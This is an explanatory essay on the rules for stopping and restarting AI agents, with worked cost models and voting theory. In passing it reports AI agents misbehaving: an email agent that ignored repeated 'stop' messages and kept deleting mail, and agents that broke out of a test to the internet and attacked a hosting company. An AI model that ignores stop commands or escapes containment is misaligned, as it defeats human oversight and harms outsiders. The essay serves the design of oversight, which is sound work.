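# Who may stop and who may restart an AI agent

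## Stopping and restarting as two separate powers

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take many steps, and act on other computer systems, with little supervision. People use agents to write code, sort email, manage calendars and place trades. An organisation that runs an agent has to decide who may stop it when something looks wrong and who may restart it afterwards. It also has to decide whether one person can stop the agent alone, and whether several people must agree before it restarts.

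The rules for who may stop an AI agent and who may restart it can differ. The term "off switch" can obscure this because it suggests a single device with a single owner. Under a rule of asymmetric authority, stopping the agent takes fewer people than restarting it. In the simplest version, any one operator (a person responsible for running or supervising the agent) may stop it, and two or more approvers must agree before it acts again. Whether the agent accepts being switched off is a separate question.

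### What there is to stop

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) borrow a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model chooses the next step, but it produces only text. When told to send an email, it outputs a request to send one. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) stresses that such a request does nothing until a program with access to the email account carries it out.

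Engineers call that controlling program the harness, or the runtime. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it turns the model's outputs into constrained actions and keeps track of the task between calls to the model. It works with tools (functions that search a database, write a file or make a payment), credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give those tools access to accounts), and a memory of files and notes that remains after a conversation ends.

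Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and an invoice arrives. The agent's program collects its standing instructions, the relevant notes from memory and a description of each tool, and sends them to the model. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details for using it, such as an instruction to pay £4,000 to a particular account. The program makes the payment with the company's bank credentials, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its step limit. The program then waits. In the kind of agent that Pirch and colleagues studied, the loop itself never ends, and a new message or a timer can start another round of work.

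Perez lists six places to halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers, and the electricity supply. A halt at any one of them is partial because other parts can keep running. If the model stops producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it already has. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may retry or send the task through another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it does not reverse payments already made.

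Different firms usually control these places, too. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. So a rule that "any one person may stop the agent" means little until the organisation has worked out how much of the agent that person can stop.

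In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, could not stop an AI agent by messaging it. Yue had connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to an email inbox and told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Because the inbox was large, the program condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and the instruction was lost. In the screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, Yue types "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent keeps issuing commands to clear the inbox. It stopped only after Yue ran to the computer and "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

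This is one user's account, and the AI Incident Database's entry on it, *Incident 1542* (2026), rests on a single news story. But the mechanism is ordinary. A typed "stop" may not reach the model, and if it does, it arrives as more text to take into account. Killing the processes, by contrast, ended the program that was running the commands.

### Kinds of halt and kinds of restart

A halt is anything that makes the agent stop, and there are several kinds. An operator who pauses an agent keeps its state, which is the record of what it has done and what it was about to do. An operator who ends the task discards that state but leaves the program in place, along with any timer set to start tomorrow's run.

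Withdrawing an agent's credentials leaves its model and program running but without access to any accounts. The withdrawal can also be partial. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that loses the authority to execute trades but may still analyse and recommend them. This is less than a halt because people may still act on the recommendations. Commercial products combine these measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials.

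Withdrawing a model is much blunter, because it affects every agent built on the model, including those nobody had complained about, although a program set up to fall back on another firm's model would carry on. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and in full on July 1, after the company had trained a filter to block the misuse the government had cited.

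Restarts also differ in how much earlier progress they keep. Restate's *a remote control for your agents*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes the two main kinds. Paused work resumes exactly where it stopped. A restart runs from the beginning by default, but the user can instead pick a step and keep everything before it.

Neither resuming from saved state nor starting clean is safe in general. Saved state can preserve the fault. If Yue's agent resumes from its last saved point, it continues from a record that no longer contains the crucial instruction. A clean start removes that record, but an invoice agent that has lost its record may pay the same supplier twice. Even after a clean start, notes in long-term memory, scheduled tasks and live credentials remain unless someone clears them. People who approve a restart therefore need to know which kind they are approving. They also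 need any scheduled task that could wake a halted agent to be turned off, because it would restart the agent without their approval.

### One payment, two people

Banks have long used maker-checker controls, also called the four-eyes principle, in which one person prepares an action and a different person must approve it. For example, a clerk enters the amount and account number for a £40,000 payment to a builder. The payment goes through only after a second employee checks the entry against the invoice and approves it, and the software rejects any approval from the clerk's own login. Maker-checker control is a form of segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone.

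There are three common ways to defeat the control, and each needs a different remedy. In collusion, the clerk and the checker agree to pay a false invoice and share the money. In an override, a manager releases the payment alone, using an emergency permission that the system grants to managers. This is sometimes the right thing to do. In a workaround, the payment goes out by an unapproved route that avoids the control. For example, a checker who is tired of interruptions may give the clerk the password, so the log shows two people when only the clerk acted.

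Computer scientists had taken up the idea by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A mechanism that takes two keys to unlock is more robust than one that takes a single key, because different people can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. They credited the point to Roger Needham, who had made it in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. The principle calls for two keys to unlock a mechanism but not to lock it again, which is a limited form of the asymmetry between restarting and stopping.

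In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that commercial computing needed its own security policy, because military rules were mainly about secrecy and businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records. Separation of duty was one of their two main defences against fraud and error. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting held that October in response to their paper. Nash and Poland examined a security product widely used for financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible separation of duty but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

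The two-person check is one case of a k-of-n rule, under which any k of n named people can authorise an act. A bank, for example, might release large payments on the approval of any two of five managers. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that a set of different people must each approve the same exact action before an AI agent can take it. It is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard. In this notation, asymmetric authority is a 1-of-n rule for stopping and a k-of-n rule, with k at least two, for restarting.

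### The four possible rules

Stopping can be easy or hard, and so can restarting, which makes four combinations. All four occur in daily life.

| | Easy to restart | Hard to restart |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to stop** | A kitchen blender: whoever is nearest presses the button, both times | A joint bank account in a dispute: either holder can have it frozen, and both must agree to unfreeze it |
| **Hard to stop** | A gym membership: a month's written notice to cancel, one click to rejoin | Shared heating in a block of flats: the residents' committee votes to turn it off in spring and on in autumn |

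The blender's rule suits cases where a mistake in either direction does little harm, as with many agents that draft text or tidy files. The heating rule suits cases where both stopping and restarting can do harm. Perez's example of a dangerous stop is a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators feared. Hardly anyone would recommend the gym's rule for an agent, but a company could easily adopt it without meaning to. For example, the engineer on night duty might need a director's permission to stop a product that earns money, while a routine software update restarts it without anyone's permission.

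*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that perhaps some AI systems that serve a group of people should shut down only when all the overseeing stakeholders agree, and others whenever any one of them gives the order. It did not say which systems should follow which rule. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully sets out when a halted system may resume. Most of what companies do in practice is not public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

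### The case for asymmetric authority, and the objections

The argument for the joint-account rule starts with the harm each mistake can do. Stopping a safe agent usually delays work, and somebody quickly notices the delay. An unsafe agent left running can delete records or send money that nobody will get back, and it may do so for days unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for making any protection system refuse access by default, since a fault that wrongly refuses access is soon noticed but one that wrongly allows it may not be. Someone who stops an agent may also have to act before all the information is in, as the Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg says in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026). A restart can normally wait for that information. OpenAI's procedure also favors stopping. Axios reports that when the company's monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause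 the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

However, stopping an agent can sometimes do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed a similar problem with files: if an owner withdraws access while someone is using a file, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may be severely disruptive. An agent halted halfway through moving a customer database could leave two broken copies. A stop that anyone can use is also open to misuse. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. These objections are strong for agents that run physical equipment or vital services, but much weaker for an agent that answers routine email.

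Making an agent hard to restart may also make people slower to stop it. An operator who knows that one click will take the agent down until three busy colleagues have met is likely to wait for more evidence, which is the delay the easy stop was meant to prevent. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, more broadly, that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the harm a shutdown does to operations and competitiveness gives companies reasons not to use it. Each extra approver adds to that harm and to the temptation to share a password.

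Requiring several signatures may also provide less protection than expected. Separation of privilege assumes that a single accident or deception will not affect both key-holders. Three approvers who read the same report and answer to the same impatient manager may all make the same mistake, in which case requiring their signatures causes delay without providing much of a check.

If any one person may stop the agent at any time, someone who opposed a restart can stop it again right after the others approve it. Everyone with the power to stop the agent therefore has an effective veto on restarting it, and a rule that requires two approvals out of five in practice requires that nobody with that power objects. Some organisations may accept this. Others will need to limit repeated stops, for example by requiring new evidence, and someone will then have to judge whether the evidence is new while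 the agent is still running.

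## How many people each decision should need

Whether an operator should halt an agent depends on how likely it is to be unsafe and on what each mistake would cost. Call the probability that the agent is unsafe p. An operator who leaves it running has a chance p of incurring the cost of a missed stop, C_miss. An operator who halts it has a chance 1 − p of incurring the cost of a false stop, C_false. Halting is the better bet when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

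p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that, for the company whose agent pays its suppliers, a false stop costs £2,000 in late fees and staff time, and a missed stop costs £18,000 in unrecoverable payments. The threshold for stopping is then 2,000/(2,000 + 18,000), or 10%. Operators should halt the agent whenever they think there is more than a 10% chance that it is unsafe, even though many of those halts will be false alarms.

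The same calculation applies once the agent has stopped. Restarting it loses £18,000 with probability p, and keeping it halted loses £2,000 with probability 1 − p. A person deciding alone would therefore stop the agent if p were 11% and restart it if p were 9%. The high cost of a missed stop doesn't show that restarting an agent takes more certainty than leaving it running, though it is the usual argument for making restarts hard. Requiring more people for a restart than for a stop has to be justified by some other difference between the two decisions.

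### Five people who can each stop the agent

Suppose five operators watch an agent, and any one of them can stop it. In a week when the agent becomes unsafe, each operator notices and stops it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All five miss the problem with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so at least one stops the agent with probability of about 0.83, compared with 0.3 for a single operator.

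Letting any of five operators stop the agent alone also makes false stops more frequent. If each operator makes a false stop in 2% of weeks, the chance of at least one in any given week is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, which is about five such weeks a year.

If two operators had to agree, false stops would happen in only 0.4% of weeks, but the chance of catching an unsafe agent would fall to 47%. With the costs above, mistakes would cost an average of £334 a week under the one-person rule, £483 under the two-person rule and £900 with no stop button. The one-person rule costs the least, but that doesn't mean everyone in the building should have the button. A sixth operator would save about £45 a week in missed stops and add £34 in false ones, and a seventh would cost slightly more than they saved.

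*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this problem in general. In its model, several people all want the common good, and each can take some action alone after estimating its value with some random error. A harmful action still goes ahead if the most optimistic person overestimates its value by enough, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows. As with false stops, if each person errs with probability p, the probability that at least one of N people errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's example, the action's harm equals the typical error in people's estimates, and with four people there is about an even chance that someone takes it.

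The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Under asymmetric authority, both forms of the curse favor keeping the agent stopped, because one nervous operator can halt a safe agent and, if the restart needs unanimity, one nervous approver can keep it halted.

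One of their remedies is for each person to set a higher bar before acting alone. Each operator should imagine being the only one of the five who is alarmed, since that is when their decision changes the outcome. In the example, if exactly one of the five operators would stop the agent, the probability that it is unsafe is 17%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the lone operator is right to stop it. The calculation assumes that the other four were watching. If they were away, their silence is no evidence of safety and the case for stopping is stronger.

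Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history seems to count against their advice, since it appears to contain many people who acted alone and were right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may be easier to remember, and that other pressures may have held lone actors back too much, in which case the curse happened to offset those pressures. The second point matters for stop buttons because operators who fear blame for an outage may already be too slow to press one, and telling them to defer to their colleagues would make that worse.

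### Why a restart might need more people

A stop is often urgent, but a restart can usually wait. If a faulty agent loses £1,500 a minute, a twelve-minute search for a colleague to approve the stop costs £18,000. This is a good reason to let one person stop the agent. Because a restart can usually wait, there is also good reason to make that decision more thorough, but this doesn't have to involve more people. One engineer who spends a day with the logs may well find more than three managers who each spend ten minutes with a summary.

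A halt is also evidence that something is wrong. With the figures above, somebody halts the agent in about seven weeks a year, and in about two of those weeks the agent really is unsafe. A halt therefore raises the probability that the agent is unsafe from 5% to 31%, which is well above the same 10% threshold it was below before. Someone now has to produce evidence of safety that nobody needed the day before. If it turns out that the operator meant to stop a different agent, the probability drops back to about 5% and there is little for a panel to decide.

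For many agents, a false stop can be undone, whereas a payment to a fraudster can't. This is one reason to put C_false as low as £2,000. But a low C_false lowers the threshold for both decisions, so it gives no reason to treat them differently. Undoing a false stop also means restarting the agent, which a demanding restart rule makes slower. If the company's panel took so long to meet that a false stop cost £10,000, the threshold would rise to 10,000/28,000, or 36%. The chance that a halted agent is unsafe is 31%, so an ordinary alarm would no longer justify pressing the button.

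The last difference is a reason not to require a large panel. After a wrongful restart, any of the five operators can stop the agent again. If they are as alert as before and act before much damage is done, they cut the expected loss from a wrongful restart by 83%, from £18,000 to about £3,000. But operators may relax once a panel has declared the agent safe, and an agent that can empty an account in a minute could do so before they react. Where both conditions do hold, the operators provide a second defence, so the restart panel doesn't need to be nearly perfect.

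### Choosing the size of the restart panel

Suppose each approver wrongly approves an unsafe agent with probability 0.2. If three approvers judge independently, the probability that all three wrongly approve it is 0.2^3, or 0.008. Extra signatures are attractive because, in this example, going from one approver to three makes a wrongful restart 25 times less likely.

Requiring more approvers also blocks more safe restarts. If each of three approvers wrongly refuses a safe restart 10% of the time, and they decide independently, all three approve it with probability 0.9^3, so 27% of safe restarts are refused. The table combines the two errors, counting £18,000 for each wrongful restart and £2,000 for each wrongful refusal. Its last column covers approvers who are not fully independent.

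| Approvals needed | Unsafe agent restarted | Safe agent refused | Average cost per halt, independent approvers | Average cost per halt, one shared judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | 10% | £1,264 | £1,264 |
| Two of two | 4% | 19% | £486 | £875 |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 27% | £417 | £841 |
| Four of four | 0.2% | 34% | £481 | £873 |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | £625 | £944 |

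Requiring all three of three approvers to agree is the cheapest option, but it saves only £69 per halt compared with requiring two. If a proper review takes more than £69 of the third approver's time, the company should require only two. Adding a fourth approver raises the total cost even if the review is free.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general theory behind such tables in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz asked how the structure of an organisation combines those errors. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. The one-person stop rule is a polyarchy, and a restart that needs every signature is a hierarchy.

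Two years later they added committees that follow a k-of-n rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the probability that a committee approves as the sum, over every number of votes j from k up to n, of

(n choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where p is the chance that one member approves. There is one p for good projects and a lower one for bad projects. Raising k always blocks more of both. Their most useful result for restarts is that the best k rises as the projects get worse. In the example, all three approvers should have to agree if the halted agent is unsafe with a probability above about 22%. Below that, any two of the three should be enough. A sensible rule might therefore ask for more signatures after a halt with a specific, worrying report behind it than after a vague one.

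Approvers can work at the same time or in turn. Working in turn saves effort because, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, the second person reviews only what the first has approved. With the figures above, three approvers working in turn do an average of 2.25 reviews per halt instead of three. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that this arrangement can also take the longest, and in practice the second approver will usually know that the first said yes.

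Counting votes is a shortcut for calculating the odds that the agent is safe. After a halt, those odds are about 2.2 to 1, and the company's 10% threshold requires at least 9 to 1. An approval is 4.5 times as likely for a safe agent as for an unsafe one (0.9 against 0.2), so each approval multiplies the odds by 4.5. A refusal is eight times as likely for an unsafe agent as for a safe one (0.8 against 0.1), so each refusal divides the odds by eight. Three approvals bring the odds to about 200 to 1. Two approvals and a refusal bring them to only 5.6 to 1, below the required 9 to 1.

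When committee members differ in skill, the best decision rule always amounts to giving each member's vote a weight that reflects their expertise and approving when the weighted votes reach a quota. The quota depends on how likely each state of the world was to begin with and on how bad each kind of error would be. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan proved this in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997), and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich restate it in this form in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (2002).

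The weights can be very unequal. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* shows that, when both answers start out equally likely and the aim is to be right as often as possible, someone who is right with probability p should get a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). One reviewer who is right 90% of the time should therefore outvote five who are right 60% of the time. Few companies know their approvers' accuracy well enough to assign such weights, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that equal votes are a natural choice when the rule has to be fixed before anyone knows who will sit on the committee. Still, the formula is a reason not to fill a panel with people who know little about the agent. Under a unanimity rule, they'll add refusals and delay, and their approvals will be worth little.

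### When approvers make the same mistake

All of this assumes that approvers err independently, which is unlikely if they all rely on the same report. A simple way to allow for this is to say that with probability c they all share one judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The chance that k approvers all wrongly approve is then:

c·p + (1 − c)·p^k

With p = 0.2, k = 3 and c = 0.5, this is 0.104, which is thirteen times the figure for independent approvers, 0.008. Adding more people barely helps, because the result never falls below c·p, or 0.1, however large k becomes. Two approvers who share a judgement a tenth of the time do better, at 0.056, than a hundred who share a judgement half the time. So once a company has two approvers, it should usually work on separating their sources of information before looking for a third.

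The operators can also make the same mistake together. If all five rely on one dashboard and act on a single shared judgement half the time, the chance that at least one of them stops an unsafe agent falls from 83% to 57%.

Approvers sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a director telling them all to approve. Agreement can then be worse evidence than disagreement. *When Consensus Acquits* makes this argument about courts whose judges may have been captured, and gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the three approvers on a restart panel will all say yes whatever they find. A unanimous approval then multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by only 1.7, while a two-to-one vote to approve multiplies them by 2.5, because the refusal proves that the panel was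 not under orders. In this example, the split vote is the better sign once the chance of such pressure passes about 32%. A panel that has never refused anything therefore deserves some suspicion, though panels should not require an objection before restarting an agent.

### When approvers think about each other's votes

Requiring unanimity can also lead approvers to dismiss their own doubts, even when they are independent and well-meaning. An approver's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else has approved, because otherwise the agent stays halted. So an approver who has found something worrying might reason, "If my vote counts, then two competent colleagues have found nothing wrong, and I'm probably mistaken," and vote yes. If everyone reasons this way, the panel loses the doubts it was set up to collect.

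Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer concluded in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a jury of strategic voters can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. As the jury grows, the chance of a wrongful conviction shrinks towards zero under majority rule but not under unanimity. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that Dekel and Piccione (2000) found the same predictions hold when jurors vote in turn.

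How much this should worry a company depends on whether it chose the right voting rule. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a result by Austen-Smith and Banks (1996): when members are equally competent, voting honestly is rational exactly when the voting rule is the best one available. In the example, three of three was the best rule, and honest voting is rational under it. An approver who has doubts, but whose two colleagues have both approved, should put the probability that the agent is unsafe at 15%. That is above the 10% threshold, so the approver should refuse.

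If the operators can be relied on to stop the agent again, a wrongful restart costs only about £3,000. The threshold then rises to about 40%, and the doubting approver should now approve the restart. If all three approvers reason this way, each approves about a quarter of the restarts they have doubts about, and the chance of a wrongful restart rises from 0.8% to 6%. It would be better to change the rule to require approval from any two of the three. With these costs, that rule averages £137 per halt, compared with £380 for honest unanimous voting, and it gives nobody a reason to vote against their own findings.

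Real people only partly follow the theory. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested it in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They put volunteers into groups of three or six, showed each person a coloured ball drawn from one of two jars, and had the group vote on which jar had been used. Under the unanimity rule, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own ball pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But overall, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. For a panel of two or three, then, strategic voting seems a weaker objection to unanimity than shared error or the number of safe restarts unanimity blocks. An approver who skims the report because two other people will read it is probably a more common danger than one who votes strategically,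 and the effect on the panel is much the same.

### Where the asymmetry should shrink or reverse

The case for letting one person stop the agent depends on how often the agent is unsafe. If the invoice agent went wrong in 2% of weeks instead of 5%, the chance of danger after a lone alarm would be only 7%, which is below the threshold. Requiring two operators to agree on a stop would then cost £198 a week, against £249 for requiring one. The two rules cost the same when the agent goes wrong in just under 3% of weeks. A company with a reliable agent and staff who often raise false alarms may therefore be better off requiring a second person to approve a stop, provided that person is close at hand.

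The change is much larger where stopping is dangerous. Suppose the agent runs the cooling in a vaccine warehouse, where a false stop and a missed stop each spoil £18,000 of stock. The threshold for stopping rises to 50%. With the same five operators, a one-person stop rule now costs £1,794 a week, twice as much as having no stop button, while a two-person rule costs £541. If two of the five operators have stopped the agent, there is an 87% chance that it is unsafe, so whoever restarts it still needs good evidence that the fault has gone. Stopping and restarting are then both hard, and the gap between them narrows, but restarting remains harder.

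Stopping an agent may need more people than restarting it when an attacker gains from the halt. Suppose an agent screens card payments for fraud. If one person can stop it, a thief needs only one operator's password. If each of five passwords has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the thief's chance of getting at least one is 4.9%, while the chance of getting at least two is 0.1%. A halt caused by a thief is also no evidence that the agent is unsafe, and every minute of it helps the thief. The company may therefore want to require two people for a stop and let one duty officer restart the agent at once. But an easy restart helps a thief who plans to take over the agent itself, so the company has to decide which attack it fears more before it chooses the rule.

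## What lets one person stop an agent in time

The calculations so far assumed that an operator who decides to stop the agent succeeds. In practice, the operator has to notice the problem, know that they are allowed to stop the agent, and reach a control that works. The system then has to accept the command as genuine, and the agent has to stop without doing new damage. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

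Adding operators makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but it doesn't make a stop button they all share more reliable. In the invoice example, five operators together had an 83% chance of stopping an unsafe agent. If the button fails one time in five, that chance falls to 67%, and adding more operators can't raise it above 80%.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents from the reports. Where the classifications differed, Perez chose between them by rules fixed beforehand or by personal judgement. Perez also dropped the incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

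Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%. Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. In one case, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as one with no stop. In the other 241 incidents, the stop usually came from a company that withdrew its product, or from a government agency, a court or an infrastructure provider. Only 32 were technical cut-offs that worked inside the system while it ran, which is what most people mean by a kill switch.

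Perez classed 340 of the 972 cases as ones where a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but someone would first have had to build the technology or obtain the authority.

The figure of 340 is probably too high. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. In 273 of the 972 incidents, they disagreed over whether a stop had been available or merely possible, and Perez counted it as available when no other rule settled the matter. Perez did this to avoid favoring the study's thesis, that legal authority is what is usually missing, but it inflates the count of unused stops. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

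The 80% also can't be read as the failure rate of stop buttons, because the database collects things that went wrong, and an agent that someone halts in time seldom makes the news. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that act over many steps with little supervision, and these include self-driving cars and robots. Something stopped 32% of them, compared with 18% of systems that only produce an output. In 35 cases, such a system had no stop but could have had one, and in 30 of those the missing piece was technical. Only six of those 30 were software agents, so the database has little evidence about agents of the kind that pay invoices.

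### Noticing the problem

Agents often work faster than people can follow, or for longer than people will watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that half of the uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, last less than about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people watch a screen closely for that long.

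Some agents run with nobody watching. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and then run without human involvement. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they have reached a usage limit.

An alarm helps only if the person who sees it understands it. In 2014, the control room at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, received several high-pressure alarms. Staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers. An operator who sees twenty harmless alerts from an agent every week may likewise assume that a serious one is harmless.

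Agents can also go wrong gradually, through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a 2026 study, *SafetyDrift*, in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If a step takes ten seconds, the average warning is 37 seconds, which is too short for someone who has to open a laptop. The monitor itself would have to pause the agent and then call a person.

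Sometimes the agent itself can alert the person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, so the people best placed to switch them off didn't know they needed to. A company that runs agents should therefore give outsiders a way to reach an operator quickly.

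Companies can measure how long this takes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording the time until a person acknowledges an alert, the time until that person is competently in control, and what the agent does in between. If the agent is losing £1,500 a minute, as in the earlier example, and the operator takes three minutes to open the alert and five more to work out which control to use, the company has lost £12,000 before the operator tries to stop the agent. A practice drill would reveal this eight-minute delay.

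### Why people leave a stop unused

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee halted the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

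Perez, who draws both accounts from press reports, contrasts Boston's campaign with Washington's earlier decision not to publicize its buttons. The machine and the button were the same both times, so what riders knew may well have made the difference. The campaign was not the only possible influence, because news of the death was also a warning, and two accidents with different passers-by prove little. But the two people who pulled at McCluskey were evidently willing to help and still didn't use the button. Operators who have never used their agent's stop control may make a similar mistake and start by arguing with the agent in the chat window, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw.

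People who know about a stop control don't always use it. When an airliner comes in to land too fast or too high, the rules require the pilots to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches, even though they have the training and the authority. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots probably learn from experience to carry on, and going around takes extra fuel and time. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

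An agent's operators face a similar temptation, since most odd behavior turns out to be harmless. Deciding in advance what should trigger a stop may help. An operator can apply the rule "stop the agent if it pays more than £5,000 to a new account" by reading a number, whereas "stop the agent if it seems unsafe" requires a judgement that the operator may later have to defend.

Permission matters too, and employers often give less of it than they think. US federal law lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but that right doesn't extend to shutting down the plant. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Refineries in the state must now let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A worker who smells gas but isn't that operator still has to persuade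 someone else. The one-person rule for agents removes that step only if the company tells its operators, by name, that they need nobody's approval.

People readily stop agents when stopping takes little effort. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed.

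However, these interruptions were mostly not emergency stops. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The data come from one company's product, used mainly for programming, and Claude itself classified the reasons. They show that people will interrupt an agent they can restart with their next message, but people might hesitate much longer if each stop meant a long wait before the agent could restart.

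Toyota designed its assembly lines so that a worker can raise an alarm without immediately stopping the line. Pulling the cord calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station. A company could copy this with a button that holds an agent's payments for ten minutes while a colleague checks, then halts the agent fully if nobody has cleared the alarm. This would suit an operator who is worried but has weak evidence, though the operator should also have a button that halts everything at once.

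### Where the stop should act

A stop button works only if it acts on the right part of the agent. The table shows Perez's six places to halt an agent, who controls each one, and what can continue after a halt there.

| Where the halt acts | Who usually controls it | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The interfaces to tools | The company using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
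| The server running the program | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | A new copy of the program, started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with its requests to tools already sent |
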